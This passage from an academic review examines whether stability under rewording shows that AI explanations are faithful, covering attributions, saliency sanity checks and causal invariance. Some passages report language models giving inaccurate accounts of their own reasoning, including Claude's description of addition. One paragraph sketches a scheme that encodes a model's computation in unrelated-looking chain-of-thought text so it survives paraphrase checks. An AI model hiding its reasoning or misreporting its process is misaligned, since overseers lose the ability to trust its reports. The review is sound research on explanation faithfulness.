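A more recent measure has the same property. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define the drift $\Delta(x)$ as the average difference between an explanation and the explanations that result from small, harmless changes. Their reliability score is

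$$\frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)},$$

so an explainer that never changes its answer gets the maximum score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues intend the score to complement tests of faithfulness, not to replace them. In their comparison, the methods with consistently higher scores included mutual information, which measures how strongly a feature and the output are associated. They describe it as a baseline that captures association over the data as a whole and does not explain individual predictions. A measure like that will naturally change little when one input does.

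Language models can come close to this limiting case in their chains of thought. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two experimental conditions. The models' closing statements about what decided the answer changed, but the step-by-step reasoning before them stayed highly similar. Reasoning that fits both answers equally well can't explain why the model gave one and not the other. GPT-4o's reasoning, however, did change with its answer, and two of the other models had only three and six cases, too few to tell. Similar texts can also differ in one decisive step, so this result is weaker evidence than identical reasoning would be.

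Text can also survive paraphrase because its meaning is part of a code. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider a test that rewords a model's chain of thought while the model is still working, to see whether its performance holds up. This is more informative than rewording the question because it can destroy information hidden in the model's choice of words. But Sheffield and colleagues describe a system that would pass, in which a small additional model translates the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into ordinary sentences and back, using a code that depends only on what the sentences mean. A passage about gardening might then stand for a step in a calculation, and would still do so after any paraphrase. The text would probably be "semantically unrelated to the model's thoughts". Sheffield and colleagues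 present this as an extreme case that someone would have to build, and they doubt that a model would develop such a sophisticated code by chance.

### Faithful explanations that change

A faithful explanation need not be stable. A third screening model might use the postcode if an application is written in full sentences and the experience if it is a bulleted list. It would reject an applicant with little experience and the wrong postcode in either format. Turning the sentences into a list changes neither the content nor the decision, but it changes the reason for the decision, so a faithful explanation has to change from "postcode" to "too little experience".

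*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's reasoning changed even though its prediction didn't. A common way to discredit an attribution method is to swap a few words for synonyms, confirm that the prediction is the same, and show that the scores have changed. But the scores may have changed because the model reached the same prediction differently. With only two possible answers, as with positive and negative reviews, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time.

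Ju and colleagues showed, without relying on any attribution method, that a model can use different information to make the same prediction after some words are replaced with synonyms. Their model has two parts. One selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the other sees only those words and decides whether the sentence is positive or negative. If the selected words change, so does the information behind the decision. The researchers searched for synonym swaps that kept the prediction but altered the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words swapped, 31.8% of sentences had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% swapped, the figure was 50.5%. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase has this effect.

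Changing the order of two names in a prompt can change the circuit a model uses to complete it. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied how small language models complete sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The answer is Kelly, whichever name comes first in the opening sentence. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt that a model completed correctly. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. When the recipient's name came second, as in this example, the model relied on a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient's name came first, that signal didn't help, and the model used more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits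 varied with the surface wording instead. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only suggestive, because a language model wrote and checked them.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several variants of each of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones. They found a circuit for each variant, then paired variants of the same task and tested whether each circuit also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant. Both circuits did in only 43 of 136 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7. However, many of the variants were not paraphrases, since they differed in details such as how many people a sentence mentioned.

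Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much less variation when they paraphrased the instructions given to models that grade texts. The circuits before and after paraphrasing overlapped about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data. The overlap dropped noticeably only when they renamed the labels of the prompt's fields. So rewording sometimes changes how a model reaches its answer, and we can't tell from the answer alone whether it has.

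The same problem arises with numerical inputs. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that if a model's behaviour changes steeply between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation will also change and so look unstable. Laugel and colleagues give the example of neighbouring data points near different parts of a classifier's decision boundary. The smallest change that would alter the classification is different for each point, so their explanations should differ too. By the ratio above, a faithful explainer would then score worse than one that always gives the same explanation.

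These cases count against treating stability as a strict requirement. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* calls a version of stability "necessary (though not sufficient)" for faithfulness, but also acknowledges that a report that changes with the framing may be accurate, because the framing may have changed the internal state it describes. The requirement holds only if the rewording doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

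Whether a faithful explanation must change also depends on how much detail it gives. "The model chose the name that appears only once" may be a fair description of what GPT-2 does with either order of names, even though the circuits differ. An explanation of the third screening model could also stay the same by stating the whole rule, including the part about sentences and lists, because the rule is the same for every application. This resembles Franklin-Hall's device of writing the background conditions into the cause, and it has a similar drawback, since the full set of conditions for a large model would probably be too long for anyone to use. An explanation that gives only the deciding fact has to change when a different fact decides the case.

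An explanation can therefore be stable, faithful, both or neither. The table shows an example of each case for an applicant with little experience and the wrong postcode. All four models reject this applicant in every wording.

| Explanation | What the model uses | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and faithful | Experience | "Too little experience" in every wording |
| Stable and unfaithful | Postcode | "Too little experience" in every wording |
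| Unstable and faithful | Postcode for full sentences, experience for lists | "Postcode" for full sentences, "too little experience" for lists |
| Unstable and unfaithful | Postcode | "Too little experience" in one wording, "weak references" in another |

An auditor who relied only on stability would trust the model whose explanations always cite inexperience even though it uses postcodes, and would distrust the model whose explanations vary because they correctly report when it has used postcodes.

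## How much evidence stability gives

Stability could be good evidence of faithfulness without guaranteeing it, depending on how often unfaithful explanations stay the same when someone rewords the question. Similarly, a doctor should take a positive medical test seriously if healthy people rarely test positive, even though the test doesn't prove that the patient is ill.

### The case for stability

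The best argument for treating stability as evidence of faithfulness is that a model's justifications will probably vary if it generates a new one each time someone asks, while an explanation that reports a real cause will stay the same for as long as the cause does. If unfaithful explanations usually arise in this way, stability would distinguish most faithful explanations from most unfaithful ones.

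In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They want researchers to evaluate models partly by their internal workings, and they argue that claims about those workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Without robustness, they say, several different interpretations can fit the same behaviour, so a robust interpretation should tend to be causally faithful. As evidence, they cite only Yin and colleagues (2021), and they report no experiment of their own. They also acknowledge that the result may depend heavily on how one measures faithfulness.

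One of Lee and colleagues' own examples shows how little reproducibility can settle. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must make the doctor masculine or feminine, and it chooses the masculine "El doctor". In the imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron, one of the network's basic units, that is active whenever the model writes the masculine "el". The neuron may detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it may detect men, which would not imply bias. Both interpretations fit all the training data. Lee and colleagues concede that both are reproducible and can be told apart only by their different predictions about unfamiliar sentences.

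Elsewhere, the paper uses "reproducible" more broadly, to require that an interpretation also hold for unfamiliar data. That makes the argument much stronger, because unfamiliar data could include female doctors, and the two interpretations differ on those cases. Paraphrasing a sentence about a male doctor doesn't test that difference, because the sentence is still about a male doctor.

### A Bayesian estimate

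Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a test result should change a probability. Let $F$ mean that an explanation is faithful and $S$ that it passes a rewording test. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(\text{not } F \mid S)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(S \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often faithful and unfaithful explanations pass. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all explanations are faithful, and that 95% of faithful explanations and 85% of unfaithful ones pass. For an explanation that passes,

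$$P(F \mid S) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.53.$$

An auditor who was undecided before the test should be almost as undecided after it.

Now suppose the auditor changes the claimed cause and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Some faithful explanations will fail, for instance because a second cause keeps the output the same, and some unfaithful ones will pass by luck. If 90% of faithful explanations and 10% of unfaithful ones pass, a pass raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 0.5 to 0.9.

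The table shows how the result depends on the pass rates, always starting from 0.5.

| Test | Faithful explanations that pass | Unfaithful explanations that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 95% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Rewording, if models invent a new reason each time | 95% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Rewording, if wording often changes how the model decides | 80% | 85% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
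| Changing the claimed cause | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The job-screening models kept citing qualifications. If models instead invented a new reason each time, stability would be good evidence of faithfulness. If the wording often affects how a model reaches its answer, many faithful explanations will change when the wording does, and stability can even count slightly against an explanation.

With the original figures, a failure changes the probability much more than a pass does, because failures are three times as common among unfaithful explanations as among faithful ones. This agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that such tests are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it.

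### Ten rewordings are not ten tests

Repeating a weak test may add little evidence, because the results may not be independent. If ten rewordings were independent tests, each pass would multiply the odds that the explanation is faithful by 0.95/0.85, and ten passes would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. This assumes that an unfaithful explanation that has passed nine rewordings is no more likely than any other unfaithful explanation to pass a tenth. But if it passed because the model gives the same reason for every rejection, it will almost certainly pass the tenth as well.

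Suppose that 80% of unfaithful explanations survive every rewording, and that each of the rest has a one in four chance of surviving any particular one. A single rewording then passes 85% of unfaithful explanations, as before. Suppose also that 90% of faithful explanations survive every rewording and that the rest survive half of them, which gives the original 95%. After ten passes, almost the only explanations left are those that survive everything, so

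$$P(F \mid \text{ten passes}) \approx \frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.80} \approx 0.53.$$

A thousand passes would give the same answer. To get beyond it, the auditor needs a different kind of test.

Scientists face the same problem when they check a result in several ways, a practice philosophers call *robustness analysis*. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* starts with the biologist Richard Levins, who asked in 1966 how ecologists could trust models that all contain false simplifications. Levins proposed comparing models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

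The philosopher William Wimsatt showed that if each of $n$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of being misleading, and they go wrong independently, the probability that all of them mislead is $p_0^n$. Three independent methods that each mislead one time in five would all mislead together less than 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to methods that share a fault, and their agreement can be spurious. Rewordings share a fault because none of them changes the claimed cause.

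Schupbach argues that independence is nevertheless the wrong requirement, because good experiments often share most of their possible faults. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jostling in water. He suspected that the pollen's unusual shape was responsible, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. He then tried powdered minerals to find out whether the motion came from some vital force in living matter, and they also moved. These experiments were very similar, but they were valuable because each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments to argue that the motion came from the liquid itself.

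On Schupbach's account, a new test adds evidence if we would expect the same result again under the favoured hypothesis but a different one under a remaining rival. Rewording a job application meets this condition when the rival is that the model reacted to a particular phrase. If the decision stays the same after the phrase is removed, that rival is ruled out. But no rewording can rule out the rival that the model used the applicant's postcode.

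*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the debate over how much robustness analysis can confirm. Some philosophers think agreement between models can suggest hypotheses but not support them. Disagreement between experiments can be more decisive. Early electron microscopes showed bag-shaped structures called mesosomes inside bacteria, but the structures appeared only with some preparation methods, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created them.

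### Different explanations for different cases

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) applies robustness analysis to methods for explaining AI models. It proposes two criteria, each of which requires explanations to agree where they should and to differ between different cases.

Let a case $z$ be an input together with the model's output, and let $E(z)$ be the explanation that a method gives for it. Let $E'(z)$ be the explanation from another method, converted into the same format. Write $d_E$ for the distance between two explanations and $d_Z$ for the distance between two cases. The criterion of *explanatory robustness* compares different methods:

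$$d_E\big(E(z_i), E'(z_i)\big) < \varepsilon,$$

$$d_Z(z_i, z_j) > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d_E\big(E(z_i), E'(z_j)\big) > \eta.$$

Two methods must give nearly the same explanation for the same case, and different explanations for cases that are far apart. The thresholds for these comparisons depend on the context.

Several methods can still agree and all be wrong, so Schuster and Boge first require each method to pass a test of its own. They call this *explanation method robustness*:

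$$d_Z(z_i, z_j) < \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; d_E\big(E(z_i), E(z_j)\big) < \delta,$$

$$d_Z(z_i, z_j) > \beta \;\Rightarrow\; d_E\big(E(z_i), E(z_j)\big) > \delta'.$$

The upper condition is ordinary stability. According to Schuster and Boge, some researchers treat it as the whole of robustness. The lower condition rules out an explainer that gives the same explanation for everything. It also counts against methods that produce much the same picture for a trained network and an untrained one.

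Taken strictly, the lower condition is too demanding. A model that decides only by experience may reject a thousand very different applicants for the same reason, and a faithful explainer would have to repeat it a thousand times. Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker version, in which distant cases only rarely get similar explanations:

$$\Pr\big[\,d_E(E(z_i), E(z_j)) < \Delta \;\big|\; d_Z(z_i, z_j) > \beta\,\big] < \lambda.$$

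Even this penalises faithful explanations of a model with one simple rule, unless $\lambda$ is large. They suggest adjusting $\lambda$ for cases known to deserve the same explanation, but that requires some prior knowledge of how the model works.

The criteria can also be too lenient, because they require explanations to differ but not to differ in the right way. If the postcode model explained its acceptances by "enough experience", accepted and rejected applicants would get different explanations, all of them false. Schuster and Boge claim only that failing their criteria is a reason for distrust. They leave it to future experiments on models whose correct explanations are known to measure how strongly passing the criteria correlates with giving correct explanations.

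### When invariance identifies causes

Invariance does identify causes under some conditions. *Two theorems on invariance and causality* (Cartwright, 2003) proves this for systems in which the causes fully determine each effect and the effect is a weighted sum of them. An equation that is true in such a system gives the correct causes and weights if and only if it stays true when we set the variables on its right-hand side to other values, singly or in any combination. Setting a variable means replacing the laws that normally determine it, so that it has the chosen value.

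Suppose that someone who smokes an amount $S$ has fingers of yellowness $F = 2S$ and a lung cancer risk of $L = 3S$. Then $L = 1.5F$ for everyone, however much they smoke. But if we bleach their fingers, $F$ no longer equals $2S$. The risk is still $3S$, so $L = 1.5F$ is now false. The equation $L = 3S$ remains true when we set $S$ directly.

Cartwright emphasises that the theorem depends on this kind of change. If we only compare situations under the same laws, such as people who smoke different amounts, every true equation still holds, including $L = 1.5F$. Rewording an application tests even less, because it doesn't change the value of the claimed cause.

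Cartwright admits not knowing how to tell, in a real experiment, whether a treatment replaces a law or only changes a value within the existing system. Kawalec (2013) objects in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention* that some correct causal equations are not invariant under a more restricted notion of intervention, and that inferring causation from invariance relies heavily on modelling assumptions.

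Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical method. It uses data from several *environments*, such as experiments with different interventions, and looks for sets of variables that predict an outcome $Y$ in the same way in all of them. A set $A$ passes if, for any two environments $e$ and $f$ and any values $x$ of the variables in the set,

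$$Y^e \mid (X_A^e = x) \quad \text{has the same distribution as} \quad Y^f \mid (X_A^f = x).$$

The direct causes of $Y$ form one such set if no intervention acts on $Y$ and the random influences on $Y$ are the same everywhere. Other sets may pass too, so the method selects as causes only the variables in every passing set. It may miss some causes, but with high probability it selects no false ones.

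The causes a stability test finds depend on the interventions. For example, a model might translate 100 English sentences into Spanish, 60 about male doctors and 40 about female nurses, all of which state the person's gender. The model uses only the stated gender, so it produces 60 masculine translations. The candidate causes are profession and gender, so there are four possible sets of causes, including the empty set. The empty set passes the test if the proportion of masculine translations is the same in every environment.

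| Environments | Sets that pass | Causes named |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences and paraphrases | Empty set; profession; gender; both | None |
| Also a version in which the nurses become doctors | Empty set; gender; both | None |
| Also a version in which the men become women | Gender; both | Gender |

Paraphrasing the sentences eliminates none of the candidate explanations. Changing the nurses to doctors rules out profession as an explanation on its own, because all the doctors were translated as masculine before and only 60 out of 100 are now. The empty set of factors still passes, since the total number of masculine translations is still 60. Changing the men in the original sentences to women leaves no masculine translations, and gender is then the only factor that appears in every remaining set.

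Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) prove in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* that, under a closely related notion of stability, the empty set is stable exactly when no intervention acts on a direct or indirect cause of the outcome. In a larger example from the paper, six sets remain stable after interventions on two variables, and only one variable belongs to all six. Adding environments can eliminate more sets but can never restore one.

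Invariant prediction can't identify a cause when the only environments are paraphrases and the wording has no effect on the output. By its standards, passing a rewording test in that case doesn't support any conclusion about what caused the output, so it can't confirm an explanation.

### Transfer to similar problems

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to filter the reasoning that language models write, inspired partly by invariant prediction. Models often perform better when the prompt includes worked examples, which they can write themselves. The usual filter keeps an example if its final answer is right. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may get the right answer by a shortcut and then write a justification that had no part in producing it. Checking only the answer can't detect this.

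The researchers' own filter tests whether the reasoning transfers to similar problems. A language model converts the written reasoning into a short program. A model then adapts the program to each of three problems with the same logical structure, changing the numbers but keeping the steps, and the researchers run each version. In the mathematics experiments, they kept an example only if all three versions gave the right answer.

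The transfer test is more demanding than a paraphrase because it changes the problem's content. With Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer filter kept 57% of the mathematics examples, compared with 93% for the usual filter. Prompts using the smaller selection raised accuracy from 58.1% to 65.3% on the hardest set of altered school mathematics problems. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary problems of the kind the examples came from.

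Ye and colleagues call transfer invariance a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. A misleading factor that works the same way in all the similar problems would pass the filter. The model that writes the program might also silently correct faulty reasoning, and Ye and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Another difficulty is that the filter checks whether the program's answer is right, not whether the model used the program's method. Claude's unfaithful account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one would easily pass, because that method works for every sum. A faithful description of a faulty method would fail, so transfer invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness. The gain in accuracy is evidence that the filter selects methods that work on new problems. A worked example needs such a method, whether or not the model used it.

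## Feature attributions

The simplest feature attributions come from deleting one word at a time. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its prediction for a text $x$, and let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the text without its $i$th word. The score of that word is

$$a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Suppose a model gives "a witty but slow film" a 70% probability of being a positive review. Removing "witty" lowers the probability to 40%, removing "slow" raises it to 85%, and removing "a" leaves it at 70%, so the scores for the three words are 0.30, −0.15 and 0.

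Each score correctly measures the effect of one deletion but can mislead about other changes. If a review contains both "gorgeous" and "seductive", and either word alone is enough for a positive verdict, both get a score of zero.

Other methods do not rerun the model for every word. A *gradient* attribution uses calculus to find how quickly the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An *attention* attribution is based on the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. For images, the scores form a heatmap that shows which pixels mattered.

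### Measuring stability

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, argue that stable attributions are useful in practice because people tend to apply an explanation of one case to others that look similar. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the ratio that Laugel and colleagues later discussed, $\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert / \lVert x - x' \rVert$, and searched for its largest value over inputs $x'$ within a small distance of $x$.

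In one test they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, but the gradient heatmaps looked very different. Their companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), reports that most methods they tried were unstable even when the model was not. This instability counts against the heatmaps, unless the network reached almost the same probability in a different way.

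The ratio leaves out the model's behavior, so a high value doesn't show whether the explanation or the model is erratic. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem with the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in different pictures. They think the explanation should probably include the noise if the goal is to debug the model. If the goal is to understand the thing being predicted, they would leave the noise out and want the explanation to be even more stable than the model. But that explanation would be less faithful, because it would omit something that affected the output.

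A low value is ambiguous too. For explanations computed from the model's output, Sengupta and colleagues bound how far an explanation can move when the input changes by $\delta$:

$$\lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert \le L_E \, L \, \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the output changes with the input, and $L_E$ limits how quickly the explanation changes with the output. An explanation can be stable because the model is stable (small $L$) or because the explanation hardly changes with the model's output (small $L_E$).

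Some later measures do take the model into account. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) describes versions that compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representations. These versions penalise an explanation less for changing when it changes because the model's behaviour did. They still can't detect a constant explainer, since its explanation never changes.

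### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the network at all. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until nothing learned was left. At each stage they recomputed the heatmap for the same picture and compared it with the original heatmap.

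In a second experiment, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't be showing what that second network learned about how pictures relate to labels.

The plain gradient passed both checks, since its heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, for instance, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores was gone. Adebayo and colleagues found that such heatmaps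 looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a trained model.

A faithful explanation can stay the same when something irrelevant to the decision changes, but the researchers had destroyed everything the network used to make the decision. Heatmaps that stay the same after that depend on the picture and perhaps on the network's general layout, but not on what the network learned.

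Later work made the check look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a faithful heatmap should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should get a low score before and after the upper layers are randomized. This doesn't explain why a heatmap would stay the same once every layer is random.

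Binder and colleagues also show that the check is easy to pass. Heatmaps of random noise do very well because the check requires change, and two unrelated patterns of noise have little in common. Similarly, a constant explainer passes a test that requires only stability. Schuster and Boge's criteria require both change and stability, so they would exclude both random noise and constant explainers.

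### Sensitivity and infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure stability and faithfulness separately. Their *max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}(E, x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert.$$

Their *infidelity* compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually happens. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, and let $I$ be a random change large enough to matter, such as blanking out part of an image. Then

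$$\text{INFD}(E, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot E(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The product $I \cdot E(x)$ multiplies the change in each pixel by that pixel's score and adds up the results. Low infidelity means that this sum roughly matches the resulting change in the model's output. If $I$ removes one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is equivalent to the one the deletion method produces.

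Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, but they ask whether reducing sensitivity moderately could also reduce infidelity. They smooth explanations by computing them for many slightly altered copies of the input and averaging the results. They prove that a smoothed explanation's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the original explanations nearby. Smoothing also lowers infidelity when, roughly, the model's responses vary much less from one copy to the next than the explanations do, and the errors in the individual explanations partly cancel out.

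Their experiments included handwritten digits and photographs. The measures differ slightly between the two, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Explanation | Digits: sensitivity | Digits: infidelity | Photographs: sensitivity | Photographs: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.23 | 1.84 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Computed to minimise infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

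Smoothing made the gradient explanation more stable and lowered its infidelity, though infidelity hardly changed for photographs. But for photographs, the explanation with the lowest infidelity was also the least stable of the seven that Yeh and colleagues compared.

They also ran a small study with classifiers when they knew what each one relied on. Each input paired a picture of a bird or a frog with a caption, and one classifier relied on the picture while the other relied on the caption. Sixteen people tried to tell from the explanations which one a classifier was using. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, 47% with the plain gradient and 50% with the smoothed gradient. The last two are no better than guessing. Each figure rests on only 32 judgements, but the gap between 50% and 88% is large.

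### When stability costs faithfulness

Other researchers describe a trade-off. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, compute attributions by minimising a weighted sum of several penalties. Two of them, for inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, are

$$\sum_n \lVert E(x_n) - \nabla f(x_n) \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n,m} S_{nm} \lVert E(x_n) - E(x_m) \rVert^2,$$

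where $\nabla f(x_n)$ is the model's gradient at $x_n$ and $S_{nm}$ measures how similar two inputs are. The first sum penalises unfaithfulness, and the second penalises instability.

Suppose the gradient for some feature is 4 at one input and 0 at a similar one. Attribution scores of 4 and 0 match the gradients exactly but differ by 4. Scores of 3 and 1 differ by 2, but their total squared error is 2. Scores of 2 and 2 are identical, but their error is 8. Putting more weight on stability moves the scores towards this last pair and, when there are many inputs, towards the same explanation for all of them. The conflict disappears only if the gradient is the same everywhere, as it is in a linear model.

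Heavy smoothing has the same effect. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), a smoothed gradient can change by at most $G/2\sigma$ times the change in the input, where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise and $G$ is the model's steepest gradient. This limit approaches zero as $\sigma$ grows.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they use different standards of faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues measure faithfulness against the gradient, so any smoothing that changes the gradient makes the explanation less faithful. Yeh and colleagues judge the gradient by how well it predicts the effects of large changes to the input. A gradient describes only the effects of very small changes, and it can vary sharply from one input to the next in ways that have little to do with the effects of large ones. Smoothing averages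 out some of this variation. Yeh and colleagues also prove that for extremely small changes to single features, the gradient itself has the lowest infidelity of any explanation, so smoothing can't lower it further.

Making an attribution more stable makes it more faithful if the instability was an error of the attribution method, but less faithful if the model responds differently to similar inputs. A stability score does not distinguish between these cases. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that an explanation's stability depends on the model's stability. If the model is stable, its explanations can be stable without losing faithfulness, but stabilizing the explanations of other models may make them less faithful.

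The right balance between faithfulness and stability may also depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite a study in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model, and with stable ones when reasoning about what would happen if the input changed.

### Comparing attributions with random choices

Removing almost any words damages a text, so a large drop in the model's score doesn't show that an attribution picked the right ones. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare attributions with random choices of the same number of words. They keep the words with the highest scores, edit out the rest, and calculate how much of the original prediction remains:

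$$\frac{s(x_{\text{kept}}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $s(\varnothing)$ is the model's score for an empty text. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and gives an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction remains. If 46 of 50 random choices do worse, the attribution has a *win rate* of 92%. An attribution that was no better than chance would win about half the time.

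Basu and Chakraborty edited out the other words both by deleting them and by replacing them with words from other texts. They tested attention and gradient attributions on seven fairly small language models and four English tasks, for 56 combinations per editing method. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56, and 14 of those 18 used gradient attributions. These often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

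Most of these 18 attributions are better described as uninformative than as worse than random, the label Basu and Chakraborty apply to all of them. Only two had win rates below 40%, and several were within two points of 50%.

The choice between deleting and replacing words can also reverse the verdict on whether an attribution is faithful. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, its attention attributions had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both figures were about 77%. Neither method is neutral, since deletion leaves unnatural fragments and replacement words may carry meaning of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as uncertainty.

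Rewording the instructions can matter as much. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the win rate of attention attributions was 72.7% with one version of the prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one. This suggests that rewording can change whether an attribution is faithful, as well as what it highlights. GPT-2 was barely better than guessing at the task, though, so the result may not hold for more capable models.

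### Measures that disagree

Even without these difficulties, accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove this with a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Their model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the score by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively.

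They compare three attributions using three measures. *Infidelity* here measures how badly the attribution predicts those four drops. *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when only the two highest-ranked features remain, so a low value is better. *Comprehensiveness* is how far it falls when those two features are removed, so a high value is better.

| Attribution | Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
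|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best by one measure. Removing the third or fourth feature alone lowers the score by only 2 or 1, so each seems unimportant. Removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely make up for the loss of the other, as "gorgeous" and "seductive" can.

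Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three measures is wrong, because they test different claims. An attribution might mean that removing each feature would have a certain effect, that the top features are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. Whether the attribution is faithful has no single answer until someone specifies which meaning is intended, and a list of scores doesn't include that information.

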